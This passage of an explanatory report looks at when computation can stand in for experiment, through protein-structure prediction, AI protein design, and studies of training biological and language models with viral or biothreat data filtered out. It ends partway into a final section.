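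Another approach is to keep the physical equations in the forecast itself. The review describes a regional physics-based model of the North China floods of July 2023. The model gave useful warning of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when researchers supplied it with Pangu-Weather's forecast of conditions around the region, compared with three days ahead when they used a conventional forecast.

Adding simulated storms to the training data would also add the simulation's errors. Forecasters can find such errors by comparing the retrained model's forecasts with the next strong storm, a check unavailable to anyone simulating a banned nuclear test.

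## Protein structures predicted before the answers were released

Every two years since 1994, protein scientists have tested prediction methods by holding back newly measured structures until the predictions are in. Drug companies have recently run a harder version of this test on structures they keep secret.

A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape takes specialised instruments and often months of work.

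### How CASP works

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind test. Its organisers ask laboratories which protein structures they are about to finish measuring, then publish the amino-acid sequences of those proteins. Research groups submit predicted structures before the measured ones come out, and independent assessors compare the two. According to CASP (2026), assessors can't compete in the part of the contest they judge, and groups that don't describe their methods get no recognition.

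These rules prevent two problems that made earlier cases hard to judge. Competitors can't calibrate a model to the answer, as weapons modelers can with the archive of old nuclear tests. They also can't revise a prediction once they know the result, as the Livermore team did with its estimate of the chance of ignition. The contest is large, too: in 2024 more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models of more than 150 targets.

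### AlphaFold 2 and the public archive

Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the 2018 CASP contest. In 2020, many of the predicted structures of single proteins were about as accurate as experimental ones, and CASP credits the improvement mainly to AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. Predictions of complexes, in which several protein chains fit together, made a similar jump in accuracy in 2022. AlphaFold 2's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with an outside academic, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

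AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, many of them from other species, rather than simulating the folding atom by atom. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. DeepMind trained the network on measured structures to predict a protein's shape from such patterns.

The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been adding to since 1971. STAT's *AbbVie, J&J to add proprietary data to AI protein model* attributes AlphaFold's success to the archive's 200,000 or so structures. Amino acids combine in a limited number of ways, and the archive covered enough of them for the model to learn what almost all protein structures look like. If that is right, most CASP predictions have been closer to interpolation than to extrapolation, because thousands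 of laboratories had already published structures similar to the withheld ones.

More capable AI has not removed the need for the archive. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (December 2026), Zheng and colleagues tested coding agents, which are general-purpose AI models that write and run their own programs. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without that access. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

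### The contests of 2024 and 2026

By 2024 the original problem was close to solved. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the competitors correctly predicted the folds of all single domains, the parts of a protein that fold on their own. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, saw barely any room left to improve backbone predictions, although finer details remained difficult.

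CASP describes the 2024 results as a possible plateau. For single proteins, this is partly because there is little room left to improve. But the organisers also list problems that current methods handle badly, including antibodies attached to their targets, which they call a major failure area. For RNA, a molecule related to DNA, AI methods were usually no better than older ones, and both failed badly when nobody had measured a related structure. Predictions of proteins bound to drug-like molecules often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where similar data were scarce.

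Comparing proteins across species usually provides clues to their structure, but it reveals little about how a particular antibody binds its target, because the body develops new antibodies within a person's lifetime.

According to the organisers, the developers' estimates of the errors in their predicted protein structures have been consistently reliable. A biologist can therefore use the parts of a prediction with small estimated errors and measure the rest by experiment. The AI weather models trained without strong storms gave no such guide to their errors, because all 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee were wrong in the same way.

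For the 2026 contest, CASP registered 269 groups and released 31 protein targets. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their candidate structures. A ranking only compares teams, so it doesn't show how close the predictions came to the measured structures.

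### Drugs that resemble the training data

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand and call its position and orientation in the pocket its pose. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together. By a common standard, a pose is correct if it is within 2 ångströms of the measured one, a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond.

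By that standard, AlphaFold 3 gets more than 75 percent of poses right on PoseBusters, a public test, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, a Berlin company that helps drug firms train AI models together. Apheris also points out that only about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 structures now in the public archive, or 4 percent, contain an approved or experimental drug.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested how much AlphaFold 3 and three similar models depend on familiar examples. They collected 2,600 structures of proteins with ligands that laboratories had released after the models' training data ended, and sorted them by how closely the ligand and its pocket resembled anything in that data. Accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the resemblance decreased. The success rate for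 the least familiar poses was about 20 percent, according to IPT's *Co-Folding Models*. The researchers concluded that the models largely memorise poses.

A structure released after the training data ended can still closely resemble something in them. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* sorts the cases in a 2,073-case version of the test by their similarity to the training data, on a scale from 0 to 100. It has 1,470 cases above 50 and only 76 below 20, so a model's average score mostly reflects familiar cases. If success rose in equal steps from 20 percent (a real result) in the least similar of the test's eight groups to 90 percent (an assumption) in the most similar, the average over all cases would be 66 percent, more than three times the rate a chemist could expect with a truly new kind of molecule.

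Newer models may do better. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, reported strong results in 2026 for its private system, IsoDDE, including on molecules very different from its training data. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University told Scientific American that handling such molecules was "the really hard problem" and that the company must have done something fairly new. His opinion carries weight because his laboratory helped develop a competing model, a public rival to AlphaFold 3. But the results come from the company's own report, and other scientists can't test the system on cases they choose.

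Another approach is to give the model relevant measurements when it makes a prediction. Walters's *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* describes PEARL, a co-folding model that can use structures from the user's own project. Its developers reported that this significantly improved its predictions. This approach helps only laboratories that already have some related structures.

### What drug companies' private data added

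Drug companies have measured the structures of many proteins with candidate drugs attached, and they keep most of these structures secret for commercial reasons. John Karanicolas of the drug company AbbVie said that the company's internal data contain exactly what the Protein Data Bank lacks, in a remark published by *Nature* and reprinted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*. Some developers also withhold data for safety reasons, by training protein models without viral data.

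AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda tested how much these data improve predictions. They started from OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3 trained on public data. Each company retrained it on its own computers with its own structures, which totaled 20,167 across the five companies. The companies shared only the adjusted parameters, which Apheris's system combined into one model. They then tested the combined model on 1,056 private structures held out of training.

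The table gives the results from Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*. The middle row is calculated from the retrained model's lead of 10 or 11 percentage points over the best public model. An interface is good if the predicted distances between the ligand and the surrounding protein are close to the measured ones.

| Model | Good interfaces | Correct poses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before retraining | 35.6% | 28.9% |
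| Best public model tested | about 41% | about 37% |
| OpenFold3 retrained on private data | 52.1% | 46.8% |

On these private structures, the best public model placed the ligand correctly about half as often as AlphaFold 3 does on PoseBusters. The two tests differ in more than how familiar the structures are to the model, so missing training data should not be blamed for the whole gap. The effect of retraining is clearer because the same model was tested on the same cases, and the number of correct poses rose from about 305 to about 494. The shared model also beat every model retrained on a single company's data, so each firm gained from structures it never saw.

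More than half of the predicted poses were still wrong after retraining. The test structures also came from the same five companies as the new training data, and a company often measures many variants of one drug on one protein. The retrained model might therefore be less accurate on another company's projects. Apheris reported these figures itself and sells the technology behind them.

The consortium's work shows that companies can use withheld data to improve a model without showing the data to one another. Other scientists benefit less, because the consortium had no plans to release its model beyond its members when it formed in 2025. Four companies are now training another shared model on measurements of binding strength as well as structures, to predict how tightly a drug binds.

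Academic scientists are trying to fill the gap with new public measurements. In May 2026 the OpenBind consortium released its first data, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). The consortium aims to build the world's largest open collection of data on how proteins and ligands interact.

### Proteins designed by a general-purpose model

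Protein design is the reverse of predicting a known chain's shape. The designer looks for a chain that will fold into a useful shape, such as one that attaches to a protein involved in a disease. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could do this with reasoning and code.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed shapes for small proteins that would attach to them. Specialised biology models then supplied amino-acid sequences for these shapes and helped choose which candidates to test. The company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets. These details come from ifeng's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

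The 10.9 percent is therefore the success rate of a combined process that included specialised models. That process also depended on earlier measurements, because the designs started from the targets' structures.

For comparison, ifeng cites a 19 percent success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two rates come from separate experiments, and the choice of targets can greatly affect the result. GPT-6.2's 35 successes were split 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 across its five targets, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). If the 322 candidates were divided equally among the targets, the success rates ranged from 28 percent to less than 2 percent.

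A second experiment started from antibodies and antibody fragments that already worked. The models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions, or 70 percent, bound the target. In a similar test on pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned versions still bound. These rates are much higher than 10.9 percent partly because changing part of a molecule that is known to bind is easier than inventing a new one.

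OpenAI also reported computer-only tests. On one set of design problems, its best internal model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. A design counted as a success if it met computational criteria for its shape, and nobody had made the proteins. oaoage notes that some benchmark results may reflect memorised examples, and that the models remain weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence.

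### What a success rate of 11 percent means

If each candidate has the same chance p of binding and the results are independent, a laboratory needs 1/p tests on average for each success. The chance of at least one success in n tests is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Average tests per success | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
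| 11% (GPT-6.2's small proteins) | 9 | 26 |
| 19% (RFdiffusion's original paper) | 5 | 15 |
| 70% (redesigned antibody loops) | 1.4 | 3 |

A laboratory that can make and test a few dozen proteins would therefore be quite likely to find one that binds, even though about eight in nine candidates fail. But planning for only 26 tests on an unfamiliar target would be unwise. For the hardest of the five targets, again assuming equal shares, the same calculation gives about 190 tests, and that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single success.

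Binding is also only the first requirement for a medicine. Scientists still have to test whether the protein attaches to anything else, stays stable, has the intended effect in the body and is safe. If, hypothetically, one in ten of the proteins that bind passed all these tests, only about 1 percent of the original designs would succeed, as in the top row of the table.

The success rate is useful because the laboratory can find out which candidates worked. Before Onava's tests, OpenAI had 322 plausible designs and no reliable way to pick out the 35 that would bind. If a rule had forbidden the tests, anyone relying on one design would have had about a one in nine chance of choosing one that binds.

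## AI models trained with dangerous biological data removed

Some developers of biological AI models remove data on dangerous viruses before training, a practice called data filtering. They want the model to predict poorly in this area, so filtering works only if the model cannot recover the missing content from the remaining data. Drug companies that keep protein structures secret, by contrast, would still welcome better predictions of those structures.

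Developers of general-purpose AI have a similar worry. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their tests did not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

Someone who holds the data that was filtered out can restore the missing ability by training the model further on that data. This gives the model results that already exist. Predicting the same results without the data is much harder, and if a model could do it, rules on who may hold such data would offer little protection.

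### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Evo 2 is an AI model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed it with NVIDIA and released it in 2025. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that the training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes all animals, plants and fungi. The data still included viruses that infect bacteria. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) gives ethical and safety risks as the reason for the exclusion.

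The developers then tested Evo 2 on human viruses. Its scores for mutated viral proteins did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in laboratory experiments. When they prompted it to produce viral proteins, the results were essentially random.

Evo 2 did well on many other tasks. In tests on a gene linked to breast cancer, it was more than 90 percent accurate in predicting which mutations were harmless and which might cause disease. Brixi and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside the model that marked the coding and non-coding stretches of human genes. The same patterns marked them in the DNA of the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. The training data did include the genomes of humans and about 15,000 other eukaryotes, which were apparently much more informative about mammoths than about the missing viruses.

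The results don't show how much of the failure on viruses came from filtering, because the developers did not train an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. An unfiltered model might have done badly too. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, found that protein models often handle viral proteins poorly even after training on them. In the database behind the models they studied, proteins from cellular organisms outnumbered viral ones by 119 to 1. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governance, cites Evo 2 as evidence that the make-up of the training data shapes what a model can do. That is very likely true, but Evo 2 alone doesn't show how large the effect is.

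EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3-open without virus-related data and without some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the company's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The training data still included 2.78 billion natural proteins. The company also trained a matching model on the unfiltered data, using the same amount of computing. The filtered model was substantially worse than the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but about as good on other proteins.

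Neither comparison accounts for model size. A larger model might extract more from the remaining data and eventually make up for what the developers removed.

### Filtering at five sizes

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids. They trained it from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

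At each model size, one model trained on all the data and others trained on filtered data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, while the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. Every model received the same amount of training, so a filtered model could not do worse because it had trained less.

One test compared laboratory measurements of how well many mutated versions of a protein worked with each model's scores for the same versions. A rank correlation of 1 means that the scores and the measurements put the versions in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. The table shows how much this correlation rose, on average, from the smallest model to the largest. The filtered models in the table were trained without any viral proteins.

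| | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered models | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Filtered models | 0.071 | 0.231 |
| Filtered gain as a share of unfiltered gain | 36% | 99% |

Filtered models gained almost as much from size as unfiltered models did on non-viral proteins, but only about a third as much on viral ones. The gap on viral proteins widened as the models grew, whereas it should have shrunk if larger models could reconstruct the missing knowledge from ordinary proteins. At 3 billion parameters, the filtered model scored 0.124 lower on viral proteins. The two models' gains from size on those proteins differed by nearly the same amount, 0.125, so the smallest filtered and unfiltered models must have scored almost equally. This means the small unfiltered model had learned little from the viral data.

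Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend on two other tasks. Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins, and the effect grew with each increase in size. It also made models with 150 million or more parameters worse at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds. For other proteins, filtering made the two largest models slightly better at this second task.

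According to Maiwald and colleagues, two other groups reported similar results for language models in 2026. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion. In both studies, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. This makes it less likely that the trend is specific to proteins.

### What the remaining proteins could teach

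The 95 percent confidence interval for the filtered models' 36 percent is wide, from 13 to 60 percent, partly because there were only 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins, compared with 186 on others. Even the top of the interval is far below the 99 percent for other proteins. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

Some knowledge from other organisms' proteins did carry over to viral ones. At the two largest model sizes, filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a mutation makes a viral protein unstable than to predictions of how it affects the virus's fitness. This fits the biology, because stability depends largely on forces between atoms, which are the same in every organism. Fitness also depends on what the protein does for the virus, which may not be predictable from human or bacterial proteins.

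When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, models with 650 million parameters became worse mainly on those groups. They conclude that their models needed data from a particular group to predict it well. The weather models trained without strong Pacific storms had generalized better to the missing cases, because they learned from strong storms in the Atlantic.

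The averages also hide large differences between groups of viruses. In the largest filtered model, most of the loss came from the one group that the unfiltered models had learned best. Some other groups showed hardly any loss on the mutation test, probably because the unfiltered model had not learned them well either. Their small losses are therefore not good evidence that the filtered model filled those gaps by itself.

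Removing more data brought diminishing returns. For models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11 percent of the training entries and the widest removed 4.8 percent, about 42 times as many. The widest filter reduced the models' ability to predict hidden amino acids in viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much as the narrowest did, although its advantage grew with model size.

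All this evidence comes from models with one design and at most 3 billion parameters. ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models, and a model that looks up related proteins while making a prediction might lose less from filtering. Applying these results to models with 100 billion parameters would be an extrapolation. The damage from filtering was still growing when Maiwald and colleagues stopped training, so they expect that more training would have increased it.

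The tests also measured how accurate the models' scientific predictions were, not the ability to cause harm. Nobody yet has a way to estimate how much a lower correlation reduces risk.

### *Deep Ignorance*

A language model learns biology from prose, where the same fact can appear in a journal article, a textbook and a news report. This makes filtering harder, because the developer has to find every document that contains it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for topics related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

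The researchers screened documents using a list of suspect terms. More than 90 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. For the strictest model, the researchers removed all the others, which made up 8 to 9 percent of the documents. For another model, they used a small AI classifier to restore some of the harmless documents during the last stage of training. They trained the filtered models slightly longer on the remaining text to match the total amount of text used to train the unfiltered model.

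The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Such tests can be misleading. Each question had four options, so blind guessing should score 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model until it scored 50 percent, only four percentage points more than choosing the longest answer.

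They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. The first dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. The second hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so that it could not compare them. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model on the first version and no better than chance on the second. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer noticeably.

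So a model trained on more than 90 percent of the original documents did not learn the missing facts from them. This is only limited evidence that models cannot infer such facts. The strict filter was designed to remove too much rather than too little, so it probably also removed many indirect hints. The tests also required immediate answers, so they measured what the models had absorbed in training and gave them no chance to work anything out.

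Although the filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject, they did well on a further set of questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little in this case, since a person who can look up the passage could use it without the model.

Filtering may also work better for removing specific scientific knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because being rude, or being willing to help with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge. A specific scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model trained without them has no obvious way to learn it unless the fact follows from other facts.

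### Working out an unnamed city

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) examined that exception with harmless examples. The researchers took GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and trained it further on thousands of statements about the distance between a well-known city and "City 50337". None of the statements identified City 50337 as Paris. The researchers did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, replacing each name with a number.

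The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances again or letting it reason step by step. The model gave the right name 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs and the five cities. It could also use what it had worked out to identify the city's typical food, giving the right answer an average probability of 57 percent when the options included dishes from neighbouring countries.

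The hints are enough because three distances usually determine a city's position. A city 16,900 km from Sydney must lie on a particular circle around Sydney. A circle around another known city crosses the first at two points at most, and a third distance usually rules out one of them.

Even a large number of distances would leave the answer open if they were to the wrong set of cities. Suppose the training data contained only distances to cities close to the equator. Any point in the north is exactly as far from a place on the equator as its mirror image in the south, so the data would not clearly separate Tokyo from its mirror image, which is about 130 km from Adelaide, Australia.

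| Known city | Distance to Tokyo (km) | Distance to Adelaide (km) | Difference (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5,310 | 5,420 | 110 |
| Nairobi | 11,250 | 11,000 | 250 |
| Quito | 14,440 | 14,540 | 100 |
| London | 9,560 | 16,260 | 6,700 |

GPT-3.5's distances were off by 283 km on average, which is more than any of the differences in the first three rows. With distances to those equatorial cities alone, it could hardly have told Tokyo from Adelaide, and thousands more like them would not have helped much. A single distance to London is enough to tell the two apart. General knowledge can sometimes rule out a candidate too. The mirror image of Paris is in the open ocean, so a model that knows some geography could reject it.

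The researchers had excluded known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one from the training data, so that the model couldn't simply pick a nearby city. When they later asked for distances to these closer cities, the model did worse, probably because it had never seen such short distances in training. It could often name Paris correctly and still misjudge how far Paris was from its neighbours, so identifying the hidden city did not correct its errors on distances outside the training range.

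Other tasks gave mixed results. Models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as x + 14, could often write down the rule, but struggled with more complicated ones. Models that had seen only individual coin flips could not reliably state how biased the coin was, but the researchers could usually tell from a model's answers whether its coin had landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Distinguishing these two cases with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model must have combined information from many examples.

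The researchers called the ability unreliable and thought the models then available were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake, because that would take much more complex reasoning. But these 2024 results probably understate what current models can infer. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the researchers compared them. Since then, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers have made large gains in science and mathematics by letting models produce intermediate steps before answering, which these experiments did not allow.

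But the model's task was also easier than recovering removed knowledge. The researchers hid only the link between a number and a city's name. GPT-3.5's earlier training had already covered Paris's location, food and distance from Sydney, so the model only had to match the number to a familiar city. A developer who filters training data tries to remove the knowledge itself. Almost every training example in the experiment also contained a useful hint, whereas hints in ordinary training data are scattered among billions of irrelevant documents.

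### Models with a cut-off date

Another way to withhold data is to train a model only on material from before a certain date. Anything discovered later can then serve as a blind test, and nobody has to decide which documents are dangerous.

Bigot and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on a protein model with 600 million parameters. They measured its perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is when it fills in hidden amino acids:

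perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct amino acid. A model that gives all 20 standard amino acids equal probability has a perplexity of 20, and one that narrows the choice to five equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 5.

| Proteins | Median perplexity |
|---|---|
| From cellular organisms, published before the model's release | 3.2 |
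| From cellular organisms, published after the model's release | 5.3 |
| From viruses | 15.3 |

The 1,723 proteins in the second row could not have been in the training data, yet the model performed almost as well on them as on older proteins. It performed far worse on viral proteins, although its training data included viruses. How closely a protein resembled the bulk of the training data therefore mattered more than whether the data included that kind of protein. This agrees with the tests on drug molecules, in which a late publication date did not guarantee that a structure was new in any important way.

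Larger models in the same family were better at modeling proteins from human viruses, but not by much. The share of these proteins with a perplexity below 5 rose from about 5 percent at 300 million parameters to about 17 percent at 6 billion. Results improved greatly for some groups of viruses and barely at all for others. Bigot and colleagues suggest that the groups that improved may be those whose proteins have relatives in ordinary cells.

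Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious test. He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of what the model would need was already in print. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). His finished theory gave about twice that, and measurements during the solar eclipse of 1919 supported the larger value. A model that only repeated the best physics of 1911 would therefore get the wrong number, so the test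 is easy to mark.

Running the test fairly would be harder. A reprint of an old book may have a modern preface, and a single misdated article could reveal the theory. Examiners who know the theory could also reveal it through their questions, since a question that mentions curved space already contains a large part of Einstein's idea.

Success would be strong evidence that a model can go well beyond its training data by reasoning, but little evidence that it can make up for missing viral data. Einstein got from the physics of 1911 to general relativity with hardly any new measurements because a few principles determine most of the theory. But the effect of a mutation depends on the details of the particular protein and the organism it comes from, and nobody can yet calculate it reliably from principles without measurements of similar proteins.

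## When computation replaced experiment and when it did not

In the eight cases, as with general relativity and viral mutations, existing knowledge sometimes left one plausible answer and sometimes many. Laser fusion has two rows in the table because its two forecasts turned out very differently.

| Case | Known | Missing | Prediction | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stockpile stewardship | Physics, 1,054 old tests, measurements of aged parts | Explosive tests of today's weapons | Whether the weapons still work | Old tests, experiments on parts, rival reviews | Assessors say yes every year, but outsiders can't check |
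| Test ban (France, India) | Data from a few last tests | All later tests | Whether simulation could take over | Secret | Both governments said yes, and a former Indian official disputed it |
| Laser fusion, 2009 | Equations, data from other conditions | Results at the new laser's conditions | Ignition by 2012 | Firing the laser | Wrong |
| Laser fusion, 2022 | Equations, four shots of a similar design | Result of the new design | About a 50% chance of ignition | Firing the laser | Ignition |
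| Seismic monitoring | Size of the tremors, yields of tests elsewhere | Soviet yields, effect of the local rock | Yields of Soviet tests | Other seismic waves, two joint tests, yields published later | Official estimates about twice too high, corrected ones much closer |
| Racing cars and aircraft | Equations of airflow, earlier designs | Exact behaviour of turbulent air | Performance of new shapes | Wind tunnels, track and flight tests | Good for aircraft in cruise, but most racing teams underestimated the bouncing of 2022 |
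| Weather | Decades of past weather | Strong tropical storms, deleted on purpose | Category 5 storms | Real storms | Far too weak, unless strong storms from another ocean remained |
| Protein structures | About 200,000 public structures | Unreleased and private structures | Protein shapes, positions of drugs | Blind tests | Very good for single proteins, poor for unfamiliar drugs |
| Filtered biological models | Non-viral proteins | Viral proteins, deleted on purpose | Effects of viral mutations | Laboratory measurements | About a third of the usual gain from larger models |

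Some of these checks were much harder to pass than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a standard proposed by the philosopher Wendy Parker. She asks whether a simulation would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis behind it were false. Ordinary weather was a weak test of the AI models trained without strong storms, because they did as well on it as the other models. The protein contest was a much stronger test, because a poor method has little chance of correctly guessing thousands of atomic positions.

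### Known equations and measured inputs

Aircraft in cruise are a good example of the first condition, that the governing equations are known. The Encyclopedia gives an even better one from astronomy, where a simulation of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment might. But that accuracy comes from centuries of tracking the planets as well as from the equations.

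Knowing the equations is not always sufficient or necessary. The 2009 fusion forecast was wrong even though its modelers had well-tested theory, and AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes without simulating how proteins fold.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equations in a simulation are often a compromise between the best description and what a computer can handle. Modelers sometimes choose equations whose errors cancel the errors of the numerical method. Such a simulation can match the data only because the errors cancel, and it may stop matching when conditions change.

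Seismic monitoring best supports the second condition, that the inputs have been measured. Estimates of Soviet yields improved greatly once seismologists measured the effect of the local rock.

The fusion simulations of 2012 predicted yields far above the real ones, even though each capsule's roughness had been measured. Osolin (2015) reported in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* that the gap narrowed significantly when Livermore's researchers added effects they had identified since the failed campaign. The earlier models had left out these effects, and no measurement of the capsule could make up for that. However, the newer simulations explained results the researchers already knew, which is easier than predicting them.

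### Similar past results

The weather experiment is the best evidence for the third condition, that past results cover a physically similar range, because the models that failed differed from the others only in their training data. Training on strong storms from another ocean helped, but training on strong storms from outside the tropics did not.

*HiLiftAeroML*'s airliner surrogates failed in the same way at steep angles. The racing-wing surrogates did not fit this pattern, because they lost accuracy even on profiles that lay between those in their training data.

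*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) provides a counterexample. The study kept the most extreme rainstorms out of the training data for StormGen, a model that generates artificial storms, because an ordinary random split can put similarly extreme storms in both the training and the test data. StormGen still produced many storms in the excluded range, some of them approaching the longest and most intense ones withheld. So a trained model can sometimes go beyond the extremes in its data. But generating a realistic range of possible storms is easier than forecasting how strong a particular storm will be.

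It's also hard to say in advance what counts as similar. The National Research Council's committee wrote that nobody had a rigorous mathematical definition of how near the existing data are to a new case. In its example of falling balls, a cautious analyst would trust the model only for the three kinds of ball already dropped, from heights of 10 to 60 metres. A less cautious one would trust it for any ball whose size and density lie among those of the three.

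Because the condition is so vague, anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying that the cases weren't similar enough. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the storm experiment, because meteorologists already knew that tropical storms get their energy differently from storms elsewhere.

### Cheap errors and rough answers

Weather forecasting is also the best example of the fourth condition, that errors can be found easily. Forecasters can compare each day's forecast with the actual weather to see how accurate it was and how much it improved on a simple guess. In the National Research Council's Oklahoma example, predicting that tomorrow's high will equal today's is accurate to within 14°F nine times out of ten, while the official forecasts are within 6°F equally often.

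Being able to test predictions easily limits the harm from bad ones, whereas the first three conditions improve the initial predictions. A laboratory could use OpenAI's protein designs even though about eight in nine failed, because it could test them all.

Checking simulations against real results has limits. Virgin Racing saw how its first car performed, but its second was hardly more competitive, and the team had far less money than its leading rivals to fix the problems. Frequent checks can also miss the cases that matter most. A weather model trained without strong storms could appear accurate for months, until a strong storm arrived. Conversely, Livermore's scientists learned from expensive, infrequent fusion shots, although it took them a decade.

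The fifth condition is that a rough answer is enough. Seismology is again the best example, because the public records made large Soviet violations very doubtful even though they couldn't show whether there had been small ones.

The committee's falling softball example shows why rough questions can be much easier to answer than precise ones. Before using any measured drop times, the committee allowed gravity to be anywhere from 8 to 12 metres per second squared and the drag coefficient to be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.0. For a standard softball falling 100 metres, the extremes of those ranges give about 4.4 and 9 seconds, so you don't need an experiment to tell whether the fall takes more than 10 seconds.

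The 2009 fusion forecast was wrong even though officials needed only a yes-or-no answer. Ignition has a threshold, so a moderate error in the simulated conditions can put the result on the wrong side of it.

Of the five conditions, having similar past results best separates the successes in the table from the failures. The 2022 fusion forecast and the predictions for single proteins had such results. The 2009 fusion forecast, the storm forecasts and the viral predictions largely lacked them. Having them does not guarantee success, as the racing wings show.

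### Confidence outside the data

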